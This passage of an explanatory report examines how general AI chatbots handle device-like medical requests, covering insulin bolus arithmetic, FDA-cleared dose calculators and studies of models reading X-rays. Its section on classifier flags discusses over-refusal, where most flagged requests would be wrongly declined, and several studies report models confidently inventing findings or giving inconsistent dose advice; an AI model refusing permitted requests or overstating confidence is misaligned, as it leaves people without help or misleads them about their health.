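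A nurse may ask whether 18 units is a reasonable basal insulin dose for a patient. This is a useful second check, but a patient could send the same message or claim to be a nurse. The request is device-like whoever sends it, so the user's role matters more for choosing a response than for classifying the request. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* includes the suggestion that regulators could treat models differently depending on whether clinicians or bystanders use them. A service that verified professional licences could make that distinction, but a public chatbot usually has only the user's word.

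A hypothetical question may be genuine, or it may be a cover for a real medical request. A novelist who asks how much insulin a character would inject after a pizza can use almost any plausible number. If the character has eaten 63 grams of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 214, the user may well be asking about a real dose. A reasonable test is whether someone could act on the answer immediately. This test would also flag some nursing exercises, but the assistant could often resolve the uncertainty by asking what the answer is for.

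The US definition of a device covers products for animals as well as people, so a question about a diabetic cat's insulin dose can be device-like. An overdose can kill the cat. The greater danger is that the assistant recognises the request as device-like but then sends the owner to an insulin calculator for humans.

A user in another country may be under different device law, but an insulin overdose is just as dangerous there. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not medical devices with a CE mark, which shows conformity with EU device rules. Location also affects which tools the user can get and how to read the numbers. A glucose reading of "12" is high in mmol/L, the unit common in Britain (about 216 mg/dL), but 12 mg/dL would be a life-threatening low.

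Recognition may also be worse in another language. Lei and colleagues found that Gemma-3, an open model from Google, refused 94% of plainly out-of-scope questions in English but only 50% in Chinese. Some other models did better in Chinese than in English, so a provider can't assume an English result applies to other languages.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a good classifier can be wrong most of the time it raises a flag, if device-like requests are rare. Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Suppose users send 1,000,000 health messages and 1% are device-like. The classifier detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

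*Caught: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500*

*Flagged wrongly: 990,000 × 0.03 = 29,700*

*Share of flags that are right: 9,500 ÷ 39,200 ≈ 24%*

The classifier also misses 500 device-like requests. The result changes a lot with the share of requests that are device-like, which varies with the source of the messages. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that medication questions made up 0.3% of one health dataset and 19.7% of another. Perhaps few of those questions ask for a dose, but the range shows how uncertain any single figure is. The next table keeps detection at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

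| Device-like share | False-alarm rate | Caught | Flagged wrongly | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 2,850 | 29,910 | 9% |
| 20% | 3% | 190,000 | 24,000 | 89% |
| 1% | 16% | 9,500 | 158,400 | 6% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 9,500 | 2,970 | 76% |

If the assistant declined every request it flagged, then in the original example it would wrongly turn away about three people for each one it turned away correctly. Tests of recognition should therefore penalise both missed device-like requests and wrongful refusals. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), which concerns an assistant for brain-wave recordings, penalises both, counting it as a failure when the assistant refuses a feasible request.

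A flag could instead trigger a second, slower check. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would keep 9,025 of the correct flags and only 891 of the wrong ones, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be right. Missed requests would rise from 500 to 975. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two classifiers are likely to misclassify the same ambiguous questions.

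The assistant could also ask the user a question such as "Are you about to take this dose?" Answering takes each of the 29,700 wrongly flagged people a few seconds. But a question is a poor response to a possible emergency, such as crushing chest pain.

The fourth premise is therefore true enough to justify a question or a second check, but not to justify declining because of one flag. Recognition also cannot be the only safeguard, because people whose requests the classifier misses will get an ordinary answer. Their safety depends on whether the assistant asks about an earlier injection before it agrees to 20 units.

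## Insulin dosing

Suppose an assistant recognises that someone wants an insulin dose. The fifth premise is that a regulated tool exists, that this person can use it, and that its result is safer than the assistant's own. Insulin should be the strongest case for this premise, because the FDA has cleared dose calculators for years and the calculation for a meal fits on one line.

### Basal and bolus doses

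A healthy pancreas releases a little insulin all day and more after food. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, so they have to replace both. Basal insulin replaces the steady release, and a fast-acting bolus covers a meal or can correct a high reading. Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, and those who inject it may need only the basal kind.

A clinician, or a patient following a plan, adjusts a basal dose by a few units after looking at several days of readings. A bolus needs a new calculation at every meal, often just before eating. The user who asked "so 20 tonight?" wanted a basal dose, while "how many units should I take for this meal?" is about a bolus. A product that the FDA cleared for one may not help with the other.

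### The bolus formula

Bolus calculators use some version of this formula:

*dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active*

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor, which some products call the insulin sensitivity factor, is how much one unit lowers glucose. Both differ from person to person, and a clinician normally sets them. The last term is the insulin still active from earlier boluses. Leaving it out can cause stacking, where a new dose adds to the effect of an earlier one.

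Take a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a ratio of 10, a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL, a target of 110, a correction factor of 45 and 1 unit still active:

*60 ÷ 10 + (200 − 110) ÷ 45 − 1 = 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units*

Now suppose the user photographed the plate and the estimate was 90 grams. The first term becomes 9 and the dose becomes 10 units. At 45 mg/dL per unit, the 3 extra units would lower glucose by about 135 mg/dL more than intended. The intended end point was 110 mg/dL, so the user doesn't have that much glucose to lose. Unless they noticed and ate about 30 grams of carbohydrate, they could develop severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose low enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness.

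The other inputs can go wrong too. Each row below makes one mistake in the same example.

| Mistake | Dose | Extra insulin | Extra fall in glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 g of carbohydrate instead of 60 g | 10 units | 3 units | 135 mg/dL |
| Ratio of 8 instead of 10 | 8.5 units | 1.5 units | 68 mg/dL |
| Correction factor of 30 instead of 45 | 8 units | 1 unit | 45 mg/dL |
| Active insulin left out | 8 units | 1 unit | 45 mg/dL |
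| Reading in mg/dL, but target and correction factor in mmol/L | About 83 units | About 76 units | Life-threatening |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. A calculator with a maximum dose would reject the 83 units, but it would accept 90 grams of carbohydrate because that is a normal amount for dinner. The glucose reading comes from a meter and the settings come from a clinic, but the carbohydrate figure is often a guess.

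### Counting carbohydrate with a chatbot

Errors within 10 grams in a carbohydrate estimate generally make little difference to glucose, but errors of about 20 grams can matter a good deal, according to Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*. They photographed 150 foods in Singapore and had a dietitian calculate the carbohydrate from the weighed portions. ChatGPT-5 was out by 8.7 grams on average, and NutriDish, an app built for this task, was out by 5.9 grams. NutriDish uses a vision model to identify the food, then looks up the nutrients in a database.

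In *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions of 124 meals instead of photographs. The descriptions gave exact weights, such as 80 grams of whole-wheat pasta with 10 grams of olive oil. Two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist agreed on the reference values. The table combines results from the two studies.

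| Tool | What it received | Estimates within 10 g |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | Description with weights | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Description with weights | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Description with weights | 89.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Description with weights | 88.7% |
| NutriDish | Photo | 80.7% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Photo | 69.3% |

ChatGPT-5 was the only chatbot to pass Zagaroli and colleagues' strictest test, which required the whole 90% confidence interval for a chatbot's average error to lie within 5% of the clinicians' average. The chatbots differed most on large meals. For meals with more than 50 grams of carbohydrate, Claude was off by more than 10 grams in 45.8% of cases.

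The two studies used different foods, so the table is only a rough comparison. Still, ChatGPT-5's two results suggest that much of the difficulty is judging a portion from a picture. Once someone has weighed the pasta, the rest is close to looking up a number in a food table.

#### Asking the same question twice

Both studies used one answer per meal, so they can't show how much an answer would change if the user asked again. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a blogger's account of their own 2026 preprint, describes a test of how much repeated answers vary. The blogger sent each of 13 food photographs to each of four models more than 500 times, making 26,904 queries in total. The prompt was adapted from one in iAPS, an open-source system that automates insulin delivery, and every model ran at its lowest randomness setting.

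The swing in the next table is the difference between a model's lowest and highest carbohydrate estimates for one photo, converted to insulin at 1 unit per 10 grams.

| Model | Median variation | Median swing | Largest swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

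The largest swing was for a photo of paella, which Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated at anywhere from 55 to 484 grams. One reader of the blog pointed out that most people with diabetes would question 484 grams. An estimate 40 grams too high is more dangerous in one respect, because it looks normal.

Consistent answers could also be wrong. A cheese sandwich contained 40 grams of carbohydrate according to the bread packet, but three of the models consistently estimated about 28 grams. Claude was 12 grams too low in all 510 of its answers. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 grams, which would mean 3.4 units too much insulin. The prompt also asked for confidence scores, but these were no help, and Claude's had no correlation with its accuracy.

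For the five photos with the best reference values, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers would have caused a dosing error of more than 2 units. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% of answers would have caused an error of more than 5 units. None of Claude's answers would have caused an error of more than 2 units. These results come from only five photos. The sandwich was probably one of them, since its reference value came from a packet, and it alone could account for more than half of GPT-5.4's 37%.

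Another reader objected that the test had no human comparison. *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs* provides one, with seven dietitians and 38 photos. The dietitians agreed with each other least about carbohydrate, and leaving ChatGPT out of the analysis didn't significantly change the level of agreement. So professionals also find it hard to estimate nutrients from photos. The blogger replied that people's estimates vary less, and that someone using an app sees a single number without being shown how much the estimates vary.

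A new photo of the same meal can also change the answer. *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* (Wang, Lane and Waki, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on pairs of photos that differed only in the camera angle or the arrangement of the dishes. GPT-5.1's answers varied more than GPT-4o's, mainly because it was more sensitive to the change of photo.

Current models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 802 meals from a trial that weighed what people ate. The average error could be small even when the errors for individual meals were large. A small average error offers little reassurance for insulin dosing, because an underdose at dinner doesn't undo an overdose at lunch. Li measured energy, not carbohydrate, so the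 results don't convert into units of insulin.

Li also found that repeated calls changed the error by at most 1.4 percentage points. The blogger advises people to ask three to five times and look at the spread. That would expose an unstable estimate, like the one for the paella, but not an error that is the same every time, like Claude's for the sandwich.

### When a chatbot chooses the settings

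Some people also ask chatbots to choose the ratio and correction factor used to calculate their insulin doses. Diabettech's *The world's first digital endo* tests TuneMyBG, an Android app that packages a user's insulin-pump data with four prompts to paste into any chatbot. The blogger ran the prompts up to 50 times on each of 11 models, always with the same 14 days of their own data.

The package seriously understated the daily insulin total. It gave about 20 units, but that covered only boluses. Scheduled basal insulin added another 16, so the real total was nearer 36. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 20 as the daily total in 49 of 50 conversations, and in 48 it lowered the pump's safety limits partly for that reason. Claude Opus 5 added the basal insulin back in all 11 conversations whose answers the app accepted.

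Clinicians use the daily total to estimate other settings, so misreading it can make those wrong too. One rule of thumb divides 1,800 by the total to get a correction factor in mg/dL. That gives 50 with the right total and 90 with the wrong one, which would make every correction dose too small. The error here began with the app, but a patient who pasted in only their bolus records could lead to the same error.

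The advice also varied between conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the correction factor in 20 of 48 conversations, to values between 30 and 180. The blogger's actual setting was 56. For a reading of 200 mg/dL and a target of 110, the correction would be 3 units with a factor of 30, 1.6 units with 56 and 0.5 units with 180. TuneMyBG would accept any of these values because it checks the format of an answer, not whether the advice makes sense.

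Some models were much more consistent. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two others left the safety limits unchanged every time. In all but one of their conversations, Opus and Sonnet also correctly attributed the blogger's overnight lows to insulin taken earlier in the evening and left the night settings unchanged. One person's record can't show how often chatbots would harm patients in general, but with some models, the blogger could have received conflicting advice by asking again.

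In *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models* (Street, January 2026), the UK's Diabetes Technology Network accepts that general models may help people make a first estimate of carbohydrate or find patterns in glucose data. But it says the models "cannot safely provide" insulin dosing recommendations, and it asks people to carefully review any suggested change to their doses or pump settings. It also advises people to give the model food weights, which fits the difference between ChatGPT-5's two results.

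The statement stresses regular contact with the diabetes team and doesn't mention regulated calculators. It also doesn't distinguish between using a model to set someone's ratio and using it to calculate a dose with a ratio their clinician set.

### How the FDA classifies dose calculators

The FDA's *Product Classification* lists "calculator, drug dose" under product code NDC, as a Class II device that needs 510(k) clearance. The regulation behind it, 21 CFR 868.1890, is titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator" and describes a device that uses equations to calculate normal lung-function values. The FDA has put insulin calculators in the same category, presumably because they also apply a known equation to a few numbers.

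Innolitics' *NDC · Calculator, Drug Dose* lists 55 cleared devices under the code. They include both hospital systems, such as EndoTool IV, and apps for patients, so an assistant couldn't treat the list as a directory of tools for the public. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA regulates at least one bolus calculator, in the diabetes app BlueStar, under a different rule.

The safety record of these devices suggests that they rarely miscalculate doses. FDA's *TPLC* database, which tracks devices while they are on the market, has about 1,400 problem reports for the class since 2021. Wireless faults account for 934 and general software problems for 414. Only four reports are coded as dose-calculation errors, and seven mention hypoglycaemia. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many doses the devices calculated, and a user who typed in 90 grams of carbohydrate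 instead of 60 might never report it as a device problem.

European Commission guidance lists software that recommends insulin doses to patients as an example of a medical device, according to the blog Diabettech. The blogger argues that TuneMyBG therefore needs review by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks higher-risk devices, even though a chatbot produces its advice.

### UpDoc, step by step

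UpDoc, the diabetes app that patients talk to, is the closest thing to a chatbot in the dose-calculator class. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database gives its number as K253281 and shows that the review ran from 29 September to 23 December 2025. The clearance letter and summary published by the FDA (2025) describe how it works:

1. A clinician prescribes the app and enters a treatment plan. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about high or low readings.
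2. The patient reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter or sensor can also send readings directly.
3. Software in the cloud applies the clinician's rule to this information and calculates the next dose. By default, one adjustment can't exceed 20% in either direction.
4. The patient gets a dose to use until the next adjustment. Increases can come every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can come daily, and repeated ones trigger a review by the clinician.
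5. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The user in the earlier conversation took 18 units of basal insulin a night and had four high morning readings. UpDoc's default limit would allow an increase of at most 3.6 units, so a dose of 20 units would be possible. But UpDoc's calculation would account for missed injections and meal timing, two possible explanations for the high readings that the chatbot never checked.

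UpDoc would be less useful to someone deciding how much insulin to take for a meal. It is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* warns that people with type 1 should not use it. The version the FDA cleared also doesn't count carbohydrates. The company may add carbohydrate counting and pre-meal corrections later without a new submission if it follows a plan the FDA has already authorised.

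#### The evidence behind the clearance

UpDoc's makers did no clinical testing for the submission. They tested the software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, and they compared it with its predicate, an existing product called d-Nav. The FDA cleared d-Nav in February 2019. It also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes from a plan that a clinician sets up, and patients enter their readings on a keypad. *d-Nav by Hygieia*, a page from the diabetes educators' association ADCES, says that d-Nav doesn't recommend a dose when the reading is low.

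Muoio reports in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* that a randomised trial published in the Lancet tested d-Nav in 181 people. UpDoc's comparison with d-Nav is therefore with a product that has been tested on patients. The comparison doesn't show that patients do as well when they report their readings in conversation, although the usability tests cover part of that question.

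#### What the deterministic core does

The FDA requires any later change under UpDoc's plan to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Deterministic logic gives the same dose for the same inputs, so engineers can test it on thousands of cases and rely on the results until somebody changes it. A language model usually samples its answer from many possible ones, so fifty correct doses from a chatbot don't guarantee that the next will be correct, even when the inputs are identical.

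Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that when a fixed core calculates the dose, the greatest risk from the language model shifts from inventing a dose to passing on the wrong facts. If a patient says "one-forty, sorry, two-forty" and the conversation software records 140, the core will always calculate a dose for the wrong reading. Innolitics recommends confirming the figures with the patient before they reach the core.

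A deterministic core would help less with a meal bolus based on a photo, because the dose would still depend on the carbohydrate estimate. An estimate of 60 grams would give 7 units, while an estimate of 90 grams would give 10.

#### What the company adds

The FDA's two published documents describe patients entering data by voice, chat or text, but neither mentions a language model. The claim that UpDoc is the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models" comes from the company's press release, UpDoc (2026), which appeared six months after the clearance.

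| | FDA record | Company's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Not mentioned | Talks to patients |
| Purpose | Insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes | A platform that adjusts medicines, arranges lab tests and coordinates care |
| Who decides | The clinician's plan determines the dose | Agents complete tasks "autonomously" within limits that doctors approve |
| Clinical evidence | None in the submission | A "landmark" Stanford trial that the founders led |

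When the press release came out, Innolitics couldn't tell whether it referred to the December clearance or a newer one. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, connects the release with the December letter. The claim about language models may well be true, since published summaries leave out much of a submission, and Innolitics notes 2024 reports that UpDoc used GPT-4 and a medical model from Google. But the public record doesn't show which model the product uses or how anyone tested it.

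The Stanford trial is weaker support for the current product than the press release implies. From March 2021 to December 2022, it studied a voice assistant that helped patients adjust their basal insulin. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that patients reached their best dose sooner than with standard care, and that the company was founded three months after the trial ended. The results support regular voice check-ins under a clinician's plan, but they don't show how well a modern language model extracts a glucose reading from a conversation.

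### Calculators a patient can get

Someone who wants a dose for a meal needs a bolus calculator, and most of the cleared ones described here require a prescription.

| Calculator | Who it is for | How to get it | Insulin still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1D1 | People aged 2 and over with type 1 diabetes who take several injections a day | Free, no prescription | Shows the last dose logged but doesn't subtract it |
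| MiniMed Go | People with diabetes who use Medtronic's InPen, with age limits that depend on the sensor | Prescription | Subtracts it |
| BlueStar CGM insulin dose calculator | Adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes who use a glucose sensor | Prescription | Can include it |

The details come from the FDA's (2025) clearance documents for T1D1 and from Innolitics' *MiniMed Go App (K253512)* and its entry for BlueStar. The predicate device d-Nav also has a plan with carbohydrate counting, again by prescription and only for adults with type 2 diabetes.

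The T1D1 app is the obvious choice for a hand-off from a public chatbot. Apple removed an early version from its App Store, and T1D Exchange describes the years of work, including an expensive usability study, that led to FDA clearance in August 2025. The app applies a standard published formula without changes. A general assistant can apply the same formula for anyone who asks, and its provider needs no clearance as long as the FDA does not regulate chatbots.

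Many people still can't use T1D1. A healthcare professional has to supply the target, the ratio and the correction factor. The App Store page for T1D1 also rules out people who don't count carbohydrate and those on a sliding scale, a system that sets doses by glucose range. People with type 2 diabetes can't use it either. The other calculators in the table require a prescription, so someone who doesn't already have one can't use them at dinner time.

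Even for someone who qualifies, T1D1's answer may not be the safest. In the worked example it would give 8 units, because it doesn't subtract the 1 unit still active. Taking all 8 would bring glucose to about 65 mg/dL, just below the usual hypoglycaemia threshold of 70. T1D1 warns about the recent injection but leaves the user to adjust the dose. An assistant that knew about the active insulin and subtracted it would give 7.

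T1D1 doesn't estimate carbohydrate either. A user who moved to it from a chat would still need a carbohydrate estimate for the meal, and might enter the chatbot's 90 grams. The calculated dose would then come from an FDA-cleared device but still be 3 units too high. MiniMed Go partly avoids this problem because a clinician can program fixed doses or meal sizes for patients who don't count carbohydrate.

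### Applying settings and choosing them

A general assistant that applies a patient's own prescribed settings is doing the same job as T1D1. If the patient supplies the carbohydrate, the reading, the settings and the active insulin, only arithmetic remains, and Anthropic's fixed-formula exclusion would probably cover it. T1D1 has the advantage of tested code that stores the settings, so nobody has to retype them at each meal. The assistant can ask whether the pasta weight was raw or cooked, or when the last injection was. None of the studies above compared the two on identical figures, and T1D1's clearance rested on software and usability tests, so which gives safer results is an open question. (*Handing off to a specialist tool* covers research on language models that use calculators.)

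The assistant may be most useful before the dose calculation. It could ask for the food's weight or packet label instead of accepting a photo, and show how much an error in the carbohydrate estimate would change the dose. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, a 20-gram error changes the dose by 2 units.

T1D1 and MiniMed Go both require a healthcare professional to provide the ratio and the correction factor, while UpDoc and d-Nav adjust doses only within a plan that a clinician has set up. An assistant that supplies a ratio for a newly diagnosed patient therefore does something that none of these four products does, and the tests with pump data give good reason to worry about the result.

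For insulin, the fifth premise is true only for some people. Someone with type 1 diabetes who injects, counts carbohydrate and knows their settings can download a cleared calculator immediately, though it may not give them a safer dose than a careful assistant would. Someone without settings needs a clinician to provide them, and T1D1 wouldn't help that person because it requires those settings.

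## Diagnostic imaging

Regulated software that reads scans is far more common than regulated software that calculates insulin doses. Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are for radiology. But a patient with an X-ray can use almost none of that software, so the fifth premise is weaker for the chest X-ray than for insulin.

### Four tasks in one question

Someone who asks "what does this chest X-ray show?" may want a description, a diagnosis or advice on whether to go to hospital tonight. If they already have the radiologist's report, they may only want help reading it. The table applies the FDA guidance on decision support to four hypothetical products for patients, one for each task.

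| Task | Example of an answer | Device function? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a written report | "Atelectasis means that part of a lung has not fully expanded" | No, it is patient education |
| Describing an uploaded image | "This shape is the heart, and its outline looks normal" | Yes, because identifying structures counts as analysis |
| Detecting or diagnosing disease | "There is fluid around the left lung" | Yes |
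| Deciding how urgent it is | "Go to hospital tonight" | Yes from an image, and probably from a report too |

A hedged answer still belongs in the third row. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses an abnormality in an image and returns a prioritised list of possible diagnoses. "This could be pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed area of lung" is such a list.

Software that never processes an image can still count as a medical device when the decision is urgent. In another FDA example, a program takes a radiologist's score from the head scan of a suspected stroke patient and determines whether to start a particular drug. The input is only text, but the output directs treatment and the doctor has no time to check it.

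The American College of Radiology reads the guidance as confirming that the FDA generally regulates online AI services that interpret medical images for consumers. A company that advertised X-ray readings to the public would therefore be subject to FDA regulation. General assistants provide the same readings but don't advertise them as a medical service.

### What the cleared software does

Imaging software for radiologists comes in three main classes, which the industry calls computer-aided detection (CADe), computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) and computer-aided triage (CADt).

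| Class | Example | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Chest-CAD, from Imagen | Which regions of this chest X-ray look suspicious? |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | QuantX | Does this lesion on a breast MRI look more like known cancers or known benign lesions? |
| Triage (CADt) | ContaCT, from Viz.ai | Does this scan of the brain's arteries suggest a large blockage that a specialist should see now? |

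Chest-CAD comes closest to meeting the opening request, but it only marks regions and gives them broad labels such as "lungs" or "bone". A radiologist can examine a marked region and decide whether it matters, but a patient would learn only that something in the lungs looked suspicious.

A patient can conclude even less from a triage tool that sends no alert. ContaCT looks for one kind of blockage, so a scan that triggers no alert could still show a bleed or a tumour. This is acceptable in a hospital because a radiologist reads every scan and the software only changes who looks first.

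### Why an assistant can't pass the X-ray on

Manufacturers sell these products to hospitals and imaging centres, which connect them to their own image archives. A patient can't buy Chest-CAD, and ChatGPT can't use it unless OpenAI arranges access with the manufacturer.

The files are another obstacle. Scanners save images in DICOM format, which keeps many more shades of grey than a phone screen shows, along with details such as the viewing angle. A CT scan may have hundreds of slices, but patients often upload a single screenshot or a photograph of a monitor to a chat. Many patients can get the original files from the hospital, but they would still have nowhere to send them.

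The software is also designed for a trained person to read the result. Makers often test a detection tool by comparing radiologists who use it with radiologists who don't. A good result shows that a radiologist and the software work well together, but not that a patient can safely use the software alone. Even if a hospital opened its tools to the public, patients would be using them outside the conditions of the test.

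#### Exceptions for heart rhythm and skin

Consumers can get some tools that analyse heart rhythm, such as Apple's ECG app, which the FDA authorised in 2018 for use without a prescription. The app takes a 30-second recording from the user's watch and reports whether the recording shows signs of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. An assistant could sensibly send someone with a fluttering heart and a suitable watch to the app, but the app can't read a photograph of a hospital ECG and doesn't detect heart attacks.

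The options for checking skin are more mixed. SkinVision, an app with a European CE mark, assesses a phone photo of a mole for signs of skin cancer. DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in 2024, is a handheld instrument for doctors. Under the FDA guidance, software that classifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign from an image is a device, so an assistant in the United States would need a tool authorised for public use before it could hand off a request to check a mole.

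The watch and the mole app both control how the user captures the recording or picture, so their makers can test them on the same kind of input that users will supply. A consumer app can't control how a chest X-ray is captured, because users don't take X-rays themselves.

### How well general models read scans

Since the patient can't access a regulated tool, the realistic alternative is for the assistant to read the image itself. General models have improved quickly at reading diagnostic images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* found that seven older models, including ChatGPT-4o, made the right diagnosis in only 17.3% of 2,520 readings.

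*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), tested five models on 50 difficult cases, each with one X-ray, CT or MRI image. Four radiologists and four trainees read the same cases. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

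| Reader | Accuracy on the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% in the web interface, 57% through the API |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The cases were difficult, so the scores are little evidence of how the models would perform on a routine film. The prompt also required a single diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty, and no sensible assistant would answer a patient that way. The mistakes are still informative. On a scan showing appendicitis, GPT-5 failed to find the appendix and settled too early on a different bowel problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro found the appendix, described the inflammation around it and got the diagnosis right.

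The second version of the test allowed models to answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes 200 cases, 16 models and a scoring system that deducts points for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from guessing, since several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Models trained specifically for medicine were among the worst in this respect, so a model labelled as medical is not necessarily more cautious.

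General models do better on exam questions. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found that Gemini 3 Pro performed at board level. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that general models tend to fail on complex cases because they lack specialist knowledge, though the company behind it makes a specialist radiology model and has an interest in that view. In the Japanese study, GPT-5.1 showed no statistically significant improvement when it was given the images, so it must have got many answers from the wording of the questions. A patient who uploads an X-ray with five words of text gives a model far less wording to use.

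#### Whether the answer comes from the image

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the image content when they answer. They took 219 images with a known lesion, such as a polyp or a brain tumour, and digitally filled in the lesion with matching tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. They asked nine commercial models a yes/no question about the lesion.

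The models were right on 83% to 89% of the original images, but they still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. Leftover traces don't seem to explain this, because specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures in one sample as successful, and the models reported a finding in 43% of those too. No model reported anything on a blank image, so they were using the picture, but perhaps only to recognise the body part and guess what usually goes with it.

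The same researchers also tested models on unedited chest films, some of which showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung.

| Model | Collapsed lungs found | Films without one correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% | 84% |

These are recent models and a condition that can kill. Suppose, for illustration, that people upload 10,000 chest films and 5% show a collapsed lung. With GPT-6 Astra's rates:

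*Collapsed lungs found: 500 × 0.41 = 205*

*Collapsed lungs missed: 500 × 0.59 = 295*

*False alarms: 9,500 × 0.03 = 285*

*Films correctly cleared: 9,500 × 0.97 = 9,215*

An alarm would be right about 42% of the time, which is a good reason to have someone look at the film. An all-clear would be wrong in 295 of 9,510 cases, or 3.1%. The risk was already only 5% before the user asked, so an all-clear provides very little reassurance.

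Training can reduce this kind of error but may make a model miss more real lesions. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as still present. On a new set of images, it recognised 48% of real lesions, compared with 74% for Gemini 4 Argon. Prompting may also help. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images, and the model it tested still offered a diagnosis for 88% of them. Asking the model to describe the visible features first reduced this to 28%.

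#### When the user adds a second picture

People often send more than one image, and a second one can mislead a model about the first. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with 80 synthetic photographs of patients. Half the photographs showed a sign of the disease seen on the X-ray, and the other half showed something similar but unrelated, such as acne instead of chickenpox.

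Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon reported a significant abnormality that wasn't there in 25% to 37.5% of photographs unrelated to the paired X-ray when given the photograph alone. Adding the X-ray raised the range to 45% to 57.5%. GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish in one photo, but reported thickened, discoloured nails when the photo was shown with an X-ray suggesting a disease that causes them. A matching X-ray reduced errors. The study had no human comparison group. The researchers chose the pairs to be deceptive, so ordinary uploads should cause fewer mistakes. These errors are still worrying, because an invented sign that fits the X-ray makes a wrong diagnosis look better supported.

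### Phone photographs, refusals and warnings

Most of these tests used clean image files, and there is little evidence on phone photographs of scans. Benelli, Labianca and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology*, tested Gemini's phone app on 182 children's X-rays, and it found 90.2% of the fractures. But using a phone app is different from photographing a monitor, which can introduce glare, tilt and cropped edges.

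*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) offers indirect evidence about phone photos. It tested models on ordinary anatomy and rare variants, then repeated the test on copies of the images with lower resolution, less contrast and added noise. Models did worse on the rare variants by a similar margin at every level of quality, so a sharper photo would not fix that weakness. The experiment doesn't show how much a real phone photo reduces accuracy.

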